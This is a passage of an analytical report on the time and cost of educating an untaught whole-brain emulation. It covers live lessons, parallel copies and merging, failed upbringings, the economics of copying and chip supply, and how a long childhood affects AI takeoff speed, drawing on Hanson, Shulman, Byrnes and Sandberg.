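The emulation is most likely to need live company in its earliest years, because babies seem to learn speech poorly from recordings. Suppose a human carer had to be present whenever the emulation was awake before its fifth birthday, and that it slept half the time. Those waking hours would have to run at normal speed, which would take 2.5 calendar years. If everything else ran at 5 times normal speed, the whole upbringing would take 5.6 years. At 80 times normal speed, it would take 2.7 years.

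The formula also assumes that a teacher is available whenever the emulation is ready for one, so teachers would have to work in shifts around the clock. If they taught for only 40 hours a week, 15,800 hours of live lessons would take 7.6 years, even without holidays. The fast parts of the education would fit easily into the nights and weekends, so they wouldn't add to that time.

An eight-hour night would last 40 subjective hours for an emulation running at a factor of 5, and almost 27 subjective days at a factor of 80. A small child shouldn't be alone for that long, so the makers would have to provide simulated company or pause the emulation until morning. Pausing wouldn't delay the schedule if the live lessons are the bottleneck, and the laboratory could rent out the chips in the meantime.

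Simulated surroundings can remove much of the need for live experience. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, warns that the slow outside world would limit an accelerated mind even at moderate speeds, so such a mind would need simulated surroundings. He notes that programs learning to play old Atari games already see thousands of frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer, while a human player sees 15 to 60. A convincing physical world is harder to speed up than an Atari game. If realistic touch needs a thousand updates a second for a person, it needs 5,000 for an emulation running 5 times faster and 80,000 for one running 80 times faster.

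For tasks that depend on facts about the real world, Spigler suggests alternating between fast work inside the simulation and slower tests outside it, using the results in the next round. Engineering would suit this quite well. An emulated apprentice could design a hundred simulated footbridges in a subjective year without waiting for every one to be built, then spend a week watching a real building site through a camera to see how workers misread its drawings.

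Fast teachers would help too. An adult copy running at the same speed could talk with the emulation at its own pace, though a second machine would double the computing bill while both were running. This also requires a working adult copy, and makers who had one might have no reason to raise a child. A chatbot would be cheaper. To match a person speaking 150 words a minute, it would have to produce 750 words a minute for an emulation running at 5 times normal speed, and today's language models can write faster than that. At 80 times normal speed, it would have to produce 12,000 words a minute, which is beyond most of them. It is also unclear whether a child whose main companion was a chatbot would grow up normally.

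Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual reality to supply nearly all the necessary experience, which implies a very small r. This is reasonable for books and films, since an emulation running at a factor of 5 can play a recording five times faster. Byrnes acknowledges that if tens of thousands of hours with real objects and people were necessary, they would limit the speed of training even on infinitely fast computers. Twenty thousand such hours would take 2.3 years, which would rule out his estimate of a couple of weeks. The risk is greater for an emulated infant than for brain-like AI, because the infant's makers can't redesign how it learns to suit the available materials.

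### Learning several things at once

Parallel experience could shorten both the fast and the live parts of an education. Byrnes illustrates this with a machine that has reached the level of an eight-year-old. Its makers create ten identical copies. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a virtual sandcastle, and so on. The idea depends on whether the makers could then combine the copies into one machine that had learned all ten things.

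He imagines that a machine-learning engineer would say yes, because artificial networks learn this way all the time, and that a biologist would say no, because brains never evolved to do it. A reader objected that the biologist's reason is no evidence that it's impossible, since animals can't split and merge and so would never have used the ability even if their way of learning allowed it. The reader also thought that the speed of each copy hardly matters if thousands can learn together, as the copies of DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero did.

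This reply removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't show that merging would work. Byrnes thinks some things must be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, but he is cautiously optimistic about merging copies that study sufficiently different subjects, if they merge and split again often enough. He doesn't know whether this would cut 30 serial years to 15, five or two.

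Extra hardware can speed up even an artificial network's training only so much. The same reader mentioned an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 updates when it learned from a few pictures at a time, but only 3,000 when each update used the whole collection. With unlimited hardware, it could in theory have finished 39 times sooner, but the 3,000 updates still had to happen one after another. An education has much stricter prerequisites than learning to sort pictures. An engineering student can't usefully study the bending of beams before learning about forces, or forces before arithmetic.

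Suppose half of the 18 years could be divided among ten copies and the other half had to be completed in order. The emulation would need nine serial years plus 0.9 parallel ones. At a speed factor of 5, and ignoring live lessons, this would take 2.0 calendar years instead of 3.6. The cost would still be $1.3 billion, because the ten machines would each run for a tenth of the time one machine would need for the divided half. Even with a million copies, the nine serial years would take 1.8 calendar years.

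Live lessons could also run in parallel, with ten teachers for ten copies. This is the only way to get below the 1.8-year limit without reducing live experience.

Merging would be harder for an emulation than for the machine in Byrnes's example, because he assumes that its makers understand its learning method deeply. The makers of an emulation may have copied update rules they can't explain. If the trucks lesson strengthened a synapse and the baking lesson weakened it, the makers would have to guess the right strength for the combined brain. Adding the two changes might preserve both lessons, blur them, or damage an older memory that uses the same synapse. Until someone shows that merging works in an emulated animal, it is safer to plan for one stream of experience.

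### An argument about a digital toddler

A dispute about a different kind of machine shows how much depends on these assumptions. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed to build an artificial toddler and then teach it. The toddler would run on CogPrime, his own design, not on a copy of a brain. He wanted about 33 people for five years and $25 million in total, and thought the work might take as little as three years or as long as seven or eight. In a comment under the post, he said that going from toddler to prizewinning scientist might not take much longer.

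His three to eight years cover building the toddler, which comes before the education that the formula measures. His $25 million budget would be small for an emulation project. At $40,000 an hour, it would pay for 26 days of running time, or about 130 subjective days at a speedup factor of 5.

In an online discussion of the plan, one critic called the toddler stage a mistake. The critic argued that a four-year-old's mind is already most of the way to an adult's, so a team able to build one could also build an adult mind or run the program faster. The critic asked why an AI should need more than five minutes of rich sensory data to reach an adult level.

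Another participant answered that a machine might not be able to learn from stored data alone. It might have to try things out on people and adjust to their reactions, as children do, and at first the only people available would be living humans, who are slow by comparison. This is the same idea as the real-time share. The participant expected learning to speed up once there were other adult-level AIs to talk to.

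The same participant also estimated the computing needed. If growing up takes about 200 million seconds of experience and a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, doing it all in five minutes requires a computer that performs nearly 10²² operations a second. The fastest computers at the time performed about 10¹⁵. The critic then relaxed the target from five minutes to five weeks, which reduces the requirement by a factor of 10,000, and suggested that changing what the machine remembers and forgets could bring another tenfold gain.

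Computers have improved enormously since then, and the number of operations the five-week version needs no longer looks absurd. But to finish in five minutes, a neuron-level emulation would have to run at about 670,000 times real time. Each step would last 0.15 billionths of a second, in which light travels 4.5 centimetres. Finishing in five weeks would require running at 66 times real time, still far faster than 20,000 chips could manage. The proposed changes to memory are also less attractive for an emulation, because they would replace the brain's tested way of learning with an untested one.

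The toddler stage is a useful point to check an emulation's development, though the critic was right that it isn't a natural place to stop. Three subjective years at a factor of 5 take about seven months and cost $210 million. By then the makers could see whether the child walks, talks and takes an interest in people. If they found a serious fault, they could avoid running the emulation for another 15 subjective years.

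### Failed upbringings

The formula multiplies the whole education by n, the number of attempts, so repeated attempts can easily matter more than everything else. With a real-time share of 0.1 and a speed factor of 5, three full attempts take 15.1 years and cost $5.3 billion. With a speed factor of 80, they take 6.0 years. A partial attempt counts as a fraction, so abandoning an 18-year upbringing after 15 years adds about 0.8 to n.

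Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need only one or two full training runs, along with many smaller studies. As far as he knows, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 at full size only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. He adds that developers could probably salvage an imperfect run instead of starting again.

Small-scale studies are harder for an emulation, since its makers can't raise a tenth of a human brain and extrapolate. They could raise emulated mice first to test whether the update rules stay stable over a lifetime, but that wouldn't reveal faults in language development. GPT-3's developers could also measure progress continuously, whereas some faults in a child's development might not show until adolescence.

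How much the makers could salvage depends on when the damage happened. If a badly planned year of lessons at age nine left the emulation frightened of its teachers, they could return to a state saved at eight and lose about one subjective year. If the rules for updating its connections had been slightly wrong since birth, every saved state would contain the effects. Correcting the rules at 15 might rescue the emulation, or the connections formed under the old rules might not work with the new ones.

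Several attempts could run in parallel to save time. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would have a 70% chance of at least one good result within 5.0 years. But attempts that share a defect aren't independent, so all three might fail for the same reason. Starting them a subjective year or two apart would let the later ones benefit from faults found in the first, and each subjective year of delay would add only a few months of calendar time.

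A failed upbringing would waste time and money, but it might also harm a child. Byrnes thinks that AIs built on the brain's principles would have a legitimate claim to consciousness and moral consideration, much stronger than that of language models. An emulation copies the brain more closely, so its claim is presumably at least as strong. Restarting a human child's life because the child was learning too slowly would be unthinkable. Being able to restore a saved copy of an emulation doesn't obviously make it acceptable, since that doesn't undo the bad year the other copy lived through.

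A laboratory that took this seriously would spend longer on animal emulations, which increases C, in the hope of reducing n. It might not run attempts in parallel, because a shared defect would then harm several children instead of one. It would also need a plan for any impaired emulation. Keeping one running costs about $350 million a calendar year, enough to pay for five subjective years of the next attempt. Pausing it would cost little more than the storage, but someone would have to decide whether to ever restart it.

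## Count how many copies one education can supply

Once a laboratory has raised one emulation successfully, it never has to raise another. It can save the emulation's state (the strength of every synapse and every other number in the model) and load it onto a second set of chips. The copy has the same childhood memories and knows the same trade. People can't be copied this way, so every new human engineer needs the full 23 years.

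A saved state is cheap to keep. If the emulation runs in the memory of 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, its state takes up at most 1.6 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage costs about $400,000 a year, compared with roughly $350 million to run the emulation. The laboratory could keep versions from ages 5, 12, 18 and 23, and go back to whichever it needed.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected the market for trained emulations to work like the market for software, where the seller charges well over the cost of one more copy to recover a large initial outlay. He later described what competition would do to pay, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* As a formula, it comes to this:

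wage = H + T/N + p

H is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, and N is the number of trained copies. The last term, p, is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work. T is paid only once, so each copy's share of it is spread over that copy's working life. With enough copies, that share is close to zero.

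### Choosing whom to copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects employers to want variety among trainees and uniformity among workers. If ten trainees differ widely, the best will probably be very good, and the employer needs to copy only that one. After copying, variety just makes work less reliable. Hanson thinks most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. The first scans would destroy the brain and be of people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would be of younger people, because they learn better.

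This works much better for adult copies than for untaught emulations. Employers who copy adults can choose among millions of people whose upbringing somebody else has paid for. The makers of an untaught emulation would spend about $1.3 billion on each extra childhood. They could save money by raising one emulation to 18, then giving ten copies different professional training. Five subjective years of training each would cost $3.5 billion in total, but the copies would probably differ less than ten separate people would.

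The economist Bryan Caplan, criticizing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), thought employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson expects the people chosen to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, but also extraverted, married and religious. Education costs the same whoever is right. But an uncomplaining worker may be a poor bridge inspector, because an inspector has to be willing to object.

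### Fresh copies and superorganisms

Copying also lets an employer avoid paying for rest. An emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of computing for each hour of work. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by spurs, which are copies made from a rested state to do a short task. A spur then ends or retires to run slowly at low cost. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but usually gives up the chance to learn from the work.

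Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a similar scheme. Employers would save an emulation's state regularly and start every short task from the saved state in which it worked best. If a task needed background knowledge, one copy would learn it first, and the employer would save that copy and make the short-lived workers from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

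Most people would presumably object to being deleted after an hour. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Replacing each worker with a fresh copy would also keep the workers' values from drifting. If copies refused deletion, the employer could pause them and pay only for storage, so the saving doesn't depend entirely on self-sacrifice.

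Shulman's most important proposal for education is to teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation. The first emulations would be too expensive for this. A thousand copies taught for one subjective month at a speed factor of 5 would cost $5.8 billion. Ten copies would cost $58 million, which might be worthwhile if one method of teaching mathematics turned out much better than the others. Testing a whole childhood this way would cost far more, and the copies taught by methods that failed would be children.

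### What copying can't supply

Fifty copies of the engineer would all share her mistakes. Suppose a checker misses one serious flaw in ten. Two engineers with unrelated weaknesses would both miss about one in a hundred, but two copies with the same gap in their knowledge might both miss one in ten, and adding more copies wouldn't help. A slow-acting fault in the update rules could be worse, because it might appear in every copy at about the same subjective age. Hanson recognized in 1994 that copies would think too much alike for some creative trades, though he thought standardized workers might do well in contract law, where they would all share one reputation.

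The makers can reuse the same childhood for an engineer and a surgeon, but each profession needs its own training. The figures below are calculated for 50 copies, assuming an 18-year childhood, five years of professional training and no live lessons.

| Arrangement | Childhood, per copy | Professional training, per copy | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 in one profession | $26 million | $7 million | $33 million |
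| Five professions, ten copies in each | $26 million | $35 million | $61 million |
| A different profession for each | $26 million | $350 million | $376 million |

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson uses this need for specialists to argue against Shulman. He argues that a group that keeps returning to one central version will adapt poorly, because the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy devoted to it. He expects a "natural efficient scale of training", with copies of one intensely trained emulation doing some range of tasks.

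Training also goes out of date. An engineer saved in 2060 and copied in 2070 would have to learn ten years of new regulations and software. Running faster helps, because at a speed factor of 5 a 40-year career takes eight calendar years, so the job has less time to change. But Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries a mind will become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. The laboratory's saved 18-year-old would then be worth more than its most experienced engineer, because it could start a new profession without repeating its childhood.

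### Combining what separate copies learn

Suppose the fifty copies each spend a subjective year on a different building site. Together they have fifty years of new experience, but each remembers only its own year. If somebody could merge the copies, the result might be a better engineer than any who has ever lived.

Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that merging minds is possible in principle. If a mind stores its memories across many synapses, as a biological brain seems to, merging means combining the changes each mind has made to its synapses. Copies are easier to merge than unrelated minds because they began in the same state. A program could match each synapse in one copy with its counterpart in another, subtract the original strength from both, and get an exact list of what had changed.

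Nobody knows how to use the lists to merge the copies. The makers would have to know which changes store something a copy learned, which are by-products of an ordinary year, and how the changes interact. A neuron fires only past a threshold, so two changes that are harmless separately could together make it fire at the wrong time. New connections are also hard to merge, because two copies that start out identical may use the same spare cells for different memories. A merged engineer who thinks of a crack in Leeds might then remember a flood in Cardiff.

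Sotala and Valpola assume that the cortex uses much the same method everywhere, that neuroscientists already understand this method fairly well, and that it can pass information between areas. They cite experiments in which surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the hearing area, which then came to represent sights. These experiments show that cortex can learn to interpret an unfamiliar source, but they provide little evidence about whether adding two lists of synaptic changes would preserve both sets of memories.

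The experiments give more support to joining two minds with new connections and letting them learn to communicate, as the two halves of a brain do through 200 to 250 million fibres. Adding fibres is easy in software. But the pair would need both sets of chips while joined, and neither could access the other's knowledge after separation. Sotala and Valpola accept that many of these questions need experiments.

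Asis's model fly would be an easy place to start. A researcher could teach one copy to avoid one smell and another copy to avoid a second, add the changes together, and see whether the combined fly avoids both. Success would be encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because different smells mostly use different Kenyon cells. A year on a building site repeatedly draws on the same knowledge of people, steel and weather, so changes from different copies could interfere with each other more.

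Until merging works, copies can pass on what they learn by writing it down. In *Re: Uploading: End of the mundane* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list exchange, Joe Jenkins imagines returning from holiday to 1,000 hours of work. He makes 100 copies, each of which works for ten hours, writes notes on what it learned, and ends. At ten minutes for each set of notes, the original needs almost 17 hours to read them all. The notes would also convey facts much better than skills.

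### How many emulations the world's chips could run

Hanson told io9 that one could train an emulation as a lawyer and make a billion copies. At 20,000 chips each, a billion copies would need 20 trillion chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2027, which implies a little over 40 million at the end of 2026. Forty million would run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and 1 per cent of them would run 20.

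Newer counts give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. It also estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, so nearly 11 million of the 16 million were new. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If additions to the operating stock grew at the same rate, about 27 million more would come into operation during 2026, bringing the total to 43 million, enough for roughly 2,100 emulations.

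These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because an emulation might need anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The H100-equivalent is also a poor unit for this estimate. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* defines it by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, but an emulation mostly needs memory. Nvidia's newer B300 performs about two and a half times as many of these operations as an H100 but has 3.6 times the memory, so it could hold more of a brain than its rating suggests. However, the emulation would then run more slowly, because each chip would have more neurons to update at each step.

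Individual companies have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, enough for 85 emulations. Nobody could run even one in 2026, and by the time somebody can, there may be many more chips, and better ones. The figures therefore indicate how much computing power an emulation needs and don't predict how many emulations there will be.

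They are also a reason not to apply forecasts about other kinds of machine to emulations. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 people with relevant expertise. The median answer was that within five years of the first such computer, their collective capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans. But Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system, which might need a tiny fraction of the chips an emulation would.

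### The price of an hour's work

Fifty copies would use a million chips and cost about $17.5 billion a year to run. Each copy's share of the $1.3 billion childhood would be $26 million, less than the cost of running it for four weeks. Hanson's comparison with software therefore holds for the cost of training but not the cost of use, since another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, while another engineer costs $350 million a year. Cheaper chips wouldn't change the proportions, because a childhood is 3.6 years of running time and would become cheaper too. The childhood would be a larger share of the cost only if the makers had paid for it when chips were more expensive.

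An hour of the emulation's thought costs $8,000 at a speed factor of 5, or 40 times a senior professional's hourly rate. At ordinary human speed, it costs 200 times that rate. These costs apply only if the emulation works all the time. If it slept and relaxed for sixteen hours a day, each working hour at a factor of 5 would cost $24,000. Using spurs would lower that to $8,000, but no further.

A machine that ran spurs around the clock at five times human speed would do 840 hours of work a week, as much as 21 people working 40 hours each. Twenty such machines, running on one per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026, would match 420 people, about the staff of a medium-sized engineering firm. The emulations would cost $7 billion a year, far more than such a firm pays its staff.

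Emulations would face stronger competition from trained AI models than from people. A 2,000-word memo takes a model about 3,000 tokens, the word pieces by which companies price output, so at $10 to $30 per million tokens it costs 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation took four subjective hours to write the memo, it would cost $32,000, several hundred thousand times as much. The emulated engineer's memo might be better, but it would have to be far better to justify that price. The chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large model at once, at 8 to 16 chips each, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

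This gap will probably last. Evolution could build brains only from living cells that survive on food, using only the learning methods such cells allow. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, but an emulation has to reproduce it anyway, while an AI company can leave out whatever its product doesn't need.

Hanson disagreed because he expected AI to progress slowly. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and their typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate the rest would take two to four centuries, which would leave emulations plenty of time to take over human work. AI has advanced much faster since then, so this is now a weak reason to expect emulations to be cheaper than AI.

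An emulation might still become much cheaper if its makers used it to train a smaller network to behave the same way, which is called distillation. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's useful work is about 600 times lower than what a neuron-level emulation needs, so the savings may be large. A small network could perhaps learn to predict what the engineer will say in the next few seconds. Teaching it how her opinions and skills change over a year would be much harder, because each example would require running the full emulation for a subjective year, which would cost $70 million.

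## Work out what the delay does to takeoff speed

A laboratory can turn one trained emulation into fifty in a day by copying it, but training the first one takes years. Suppose the laboratory first runs an untaught emulation in January 2060. With a speed factor of 5 and a real-time share of 0.1, an 18-year upbringing ends in January 2065. Suppose also that copies of the trained emulation then need six months to produce a superintelligence. Two careful people could disagree about how fast this takeoff was, because it took five and a half years from the first run but six months from the end of the upbringing.

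### Where the clock starts

This takeoff lasts five and a half years if we count from the first run, and childhood takes up nearly all of that time. If we count from adult ability instead, the takeoff lasts six months and the childhood is warning time. Another year of childhood would raise the first figure to six and a half years and leave the second unchanged.

The starting point hardly matters for an adult copy, because the copy may be ready for work soon after its first run. This makes the transition more abrupt, since outsiders might learn that emulation works at about the same time as the first emulations start doing research.

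A warning only helps people who notice it and believe it. In mid-2062, the laboratory would have an emulation with roughly the abilities of a nine-year-old, and it would earn nothing. The laboratory would already have shown that an emulated brain can learn, which is the hard part, but a finance minister could reasonably see only a large expense and a child's abilities. If the laboratory kept quiet, outsiders would see only an ordinary data centre.

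### Effort, recalcitrance and waiting

Bostrom's account of takeoff rests on a ratio, which Byrnes also uses in *Foom & Doom 1*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a machine's design, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If recalcitrance stays the same, ten times as much optimization power makes the machine improve ten times as fast.

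A childhood doesn't fit this ratio well, because an emulated child won't grow up ten times faster when its makers hire ten times as many researchers. It is clearer to count the waiting separately. Let D be the effort per year, R the effort that one redesign needs, and L the calendar time a redesigned brain spends learning before it is useful. Then

time for one redesign = R/D + L

This calculation is the report's own, not Bostrom's. If the design work takes two years and the upbringing takes 5.0, each redesign takes 7.0 years. Ten times the design effort reduces this to 5.2 years, and unlimited design effort reduces it to 5.0. Effort can shorten the upbringing too, but only by raising the speed factor, reducing the real-time share or cutting part of the curriculum.

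How often the laboratory has to wait depends on what it improves. Moving the graduate to a faster computer requires no new learning, and neither does making its code more efficient without changing its behaviour. Byrnes lists other ways to improve on a human brain, including more neurons, stronger intellectual curiosity, and merging what several copies have learned. A graduate that received extra neurons would have to learn to use them, but might keep its language and schooling. New update rules or a new wiring plan could cause a much longer delay, because the old connection strengths might be useless in the new brain, and the graduate would then have to start again as an infant. The laboratory would have a strong reason to try every improvement that preserves the graduate's education first.

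If such improvements are enough, the laboratory waits only once, and Bostrom's ratio describes what happens afterwards. The wait could make the jump sharper, because chips keep accumulating during it. AI 2027 projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, which would multiply it by 58 in five years. A laboratory whose share of the chips could run 20 emulations in January 2060 could run more than 1,100 in January 2065, and they could all start work in the same week. That growth rate is not a safe assumption for the 2060s. But even if the stock only doubled every two years, after five years the laboratory could put more than five times as many emulations to work as it could have run at the beginning.

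### Five generations of redesigned brains

In the slow case, every redesigned brain has to grow up from birth. Suppose each generation needs an 18-year education, and the speed factor starts at 5 and doubles with each generation.

| Generation | Speed factor | Years with no real-time share | Years with a real-time share of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
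| 4 | 40 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 7.0 | 15.3 |

With no real-time share, each childhood takes half as long as the one before, and the total never exceeds 7.2 years, however many generations there are. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that works the same way. If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and the researchers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. By this reasoning, speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, though he thinks computers could improve enormously before reaching those limits.

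With a real-time share of 0.1, every generation takes at least 1.8 years, so the time per generation levels off instead of continuing to shrink. Ten generations would take about 24 years with live learning, compared with 7.2 years without it.

The example keeps the totals low by assuming that every upbringing succeeds at the first attempt, that the next design is ready as soon as the previous generation graduates, that start-up takes no time, and that somebody has already built the faster computers. If each generation needed two full attempts, the totals would double to 14 and 31 years. A year of chip-making between generations would add four years to either total. If the speed factor stayed at 5, five generations would take 18 years with no live learning and 25 with it. A factor of 80 is far beyond what a neuron-level emulation could reach on today's chips, so the later brains would have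 to be much easier to simulate.

The example also covers only speed. Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and points out that people in a simulated world might not notice if their whole world sped up. The fifth generation in the table thinks 16 times as fast as the first, but it might be no cleverer. To count as superintelligent, it would probably need better ideas as well as faster thinking, and the table doesn't show how many generations that would take.

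### Hanson and Shulman on emulations

The best-known argument about this predates most of the estimates. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collect their blog posts from late 2008 on whether an AI could improve so quickly that it or its owners would outrun everyone else, which they call "foom". Several of the posts are about emulations, including guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller.

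Hanson expected emulations to transform the economy without giving anyone control of it. He imagined many companies spending up to a decade on the problem, with most failing and one making an emulation that was sane and cooperative. He couldn't see how that company would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because information leaks and there are only so many ways to copy a brain. He expected the leader to then cut costs by simplifying the emulation, with large savings at first and smaller ones later. Selling the product would take further months or years, while regulators approved it and customers reorganized their businesses around it.

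Shulman replied with a small model. Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, h the amount of computing hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Knowledge grows by one researcher-year for every year an emulation works, and more knowledge lets the same hardware run more emulations. If doubling knowledge always doubles e, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware multiplies the growth rate by ten. If doubling knowledge raises e by only 41%, the growth rate falls over time. Shulman argued that a small difference in this relationship, or a sudden increase in hardware, could turn slow growth into explosive growth. A government could cause such an increase by handing over the nation's server farms.

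In the model, every emulation is a trained researcher. Shulman had copies of adults in mind, and he expected one of them to quickly study anything it didn't know before the project copied it many times. At a speed factor of 5, two years of study would take about five months. But an untaught emulation would first need a childhood and professional training. Shulman also imagined emulations that could spend a century studying in eight hours, which means running about 110,000 times as fast as a person. At a factor of 5, that century would take 20 years.

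The explosion he describes also begins only when an emulated researcher costs less than a human one. The emulation would cost about 40 times as much per hour as a senior professional, so its price would have to fall a lot first.

Hanson objected mainly that a company that made emulations cheaply would become rich but have no special advantage at finding the next improvement, because rivals could spend money on research too. If it used an emulation in its own laboratory, it would give up whatever a customer would have paid for it. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make cheap emulations, so it would get far more research per dollar than its rivals. He also doubted that lenders or property rights would matter much by then, since any government that understood the technology would take over the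 company.

A long education makes a leaked design less useful to rivals, because a competitor that learns the design a year after the first run still has to raise its own child emulation. At the same speed it will finish about a year behind, but it might well go faster. If the leader stays at a speed factor of 5, its education takes 5.0 years. A rival that starts a year later at a factor of 10 needs 3.4 years and finishes about seven months earlier. The leader could prevent this by moving its half-grown emulation to equally fast machines. A rival that stole the saved state, however, would get the whole education at once.

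Miller thought the first emulation might run at a tenth of human speed. He suggested that a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours to prove that it had succeeded. That is long enough for a copy of an adult to hold a conversation, but at that speed an untaught emulation would experience only about four days, too little time to learn to talk. Miller also expected governments to start racing one another years before emulations became cheap, because everyone would see what was coming. Seeing an emulation go through childhood might set off the same race. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", and a takeoff that begins with five years of school is probably slow enough to attract investors.

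### Whether computers, scanners or neuroscience arrive last

How fast the first emulation's childhood runs depends partly on what delayed the project. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates 100,000 possible futures in which emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met: a fast enough computer at an affordable price, a machine that can scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

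| Last to arrive | Main model | With an older data set on computer prices | What it would mean for an untaught emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% | A slow start, few copies and plenty of warning |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A fast childhood, then possibly a great many copies |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Much the same, with few brains to copy from |

The last column is based partly on Sandberg's discussion and partly on inference. If computing arrives last, researchers will probably have emulated small animals for years and be waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human. In the model, the first emulation runs in real time, so a childhood would begin at a speed factor of 1. If the factor then doubled every two years, the emulation would live through 18 years in 5.7 calendar years, ignoring live lessons.

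If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a breakthrough could surprise people who had long since stopped following the field. There might also be a lot of spare computing power, which Sandberg calls overshoot and measures by how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the first day. When computing is the bottleneck, it would buy at most one. When neuroscience or scanning is the bottleneck, the most typical results are below a thousand, but a quarter of all results are several billion or more. Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take those extremes. He compares them with a scenario he and Shulman discussed in 2010, in which hardware improves quickly but software holds up progress.

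Spare computing would make the arrival of adult copies extremely sudden. With untaught emulations, there would still be some warning even after a surprise breakthrough, because somebody would have to raise the first one. The warning would be short, though, if there was enough computing to run that emulation very fast and simulated teachers could keep up.

Sandberg's median date for the first emulation is 2064, and half of the successful scenarios fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. With the older data on computer prices, the median moves only to 2059, but neuroscience replaces computing as the most common bottleneck. Neither the dates nor the bottleneck is very reliable, since Sandberg chose most of the inputs himself and describes them as guesses. He assumed, for instance, that serious work on scanning would start within 30 years. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston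 and colleagues surveyed put the median around 2125, about 60 years later than Sandberg's. All these dates are for when an emulation first runs, before any upbringing.

### More researchers, smaller gains

Some of Hanson's critics thought the age of emulations would last only hours, because emulated researchers would invent better AI almost immediately. They assumed a million copies of researchers who are each a hundred times as productive as the average, running a million times faster than people. That is 100 billion times the effort of a thousand ordinary researchers, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

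Hanson answered that research has diminishing returns. Where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many make progress ten times as fast. Diminishing returns can't be his whole answer, because the square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of work would still take only eight hours. Most of the delay has to come from the cost, his other objection. An emulation that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this research team would use as much computing as a trillion emulations at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anybody could pay for that.

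With smaller numbers, the square root matters more. If 1,100 emulations running at 5 times human speed joined a field of 5,500 human researchers, they would double the total effort but speed up progress by only about 41%.

Hanson has suggested that an emulation economy could double every month, so the ten doublings he expected before ordinary AI caught up would take ten months. A typical emulation would experience each doubling as at least a century, which implies a speed factor of about 1,200. At a factor of 5, an 18-year childhood would last 43 months, during which the economy would double 43 times. An economy that depends on neuron-level emulations could grow that fast only if it mainly used adult copies, and even they would struggle to keep their training up to date.

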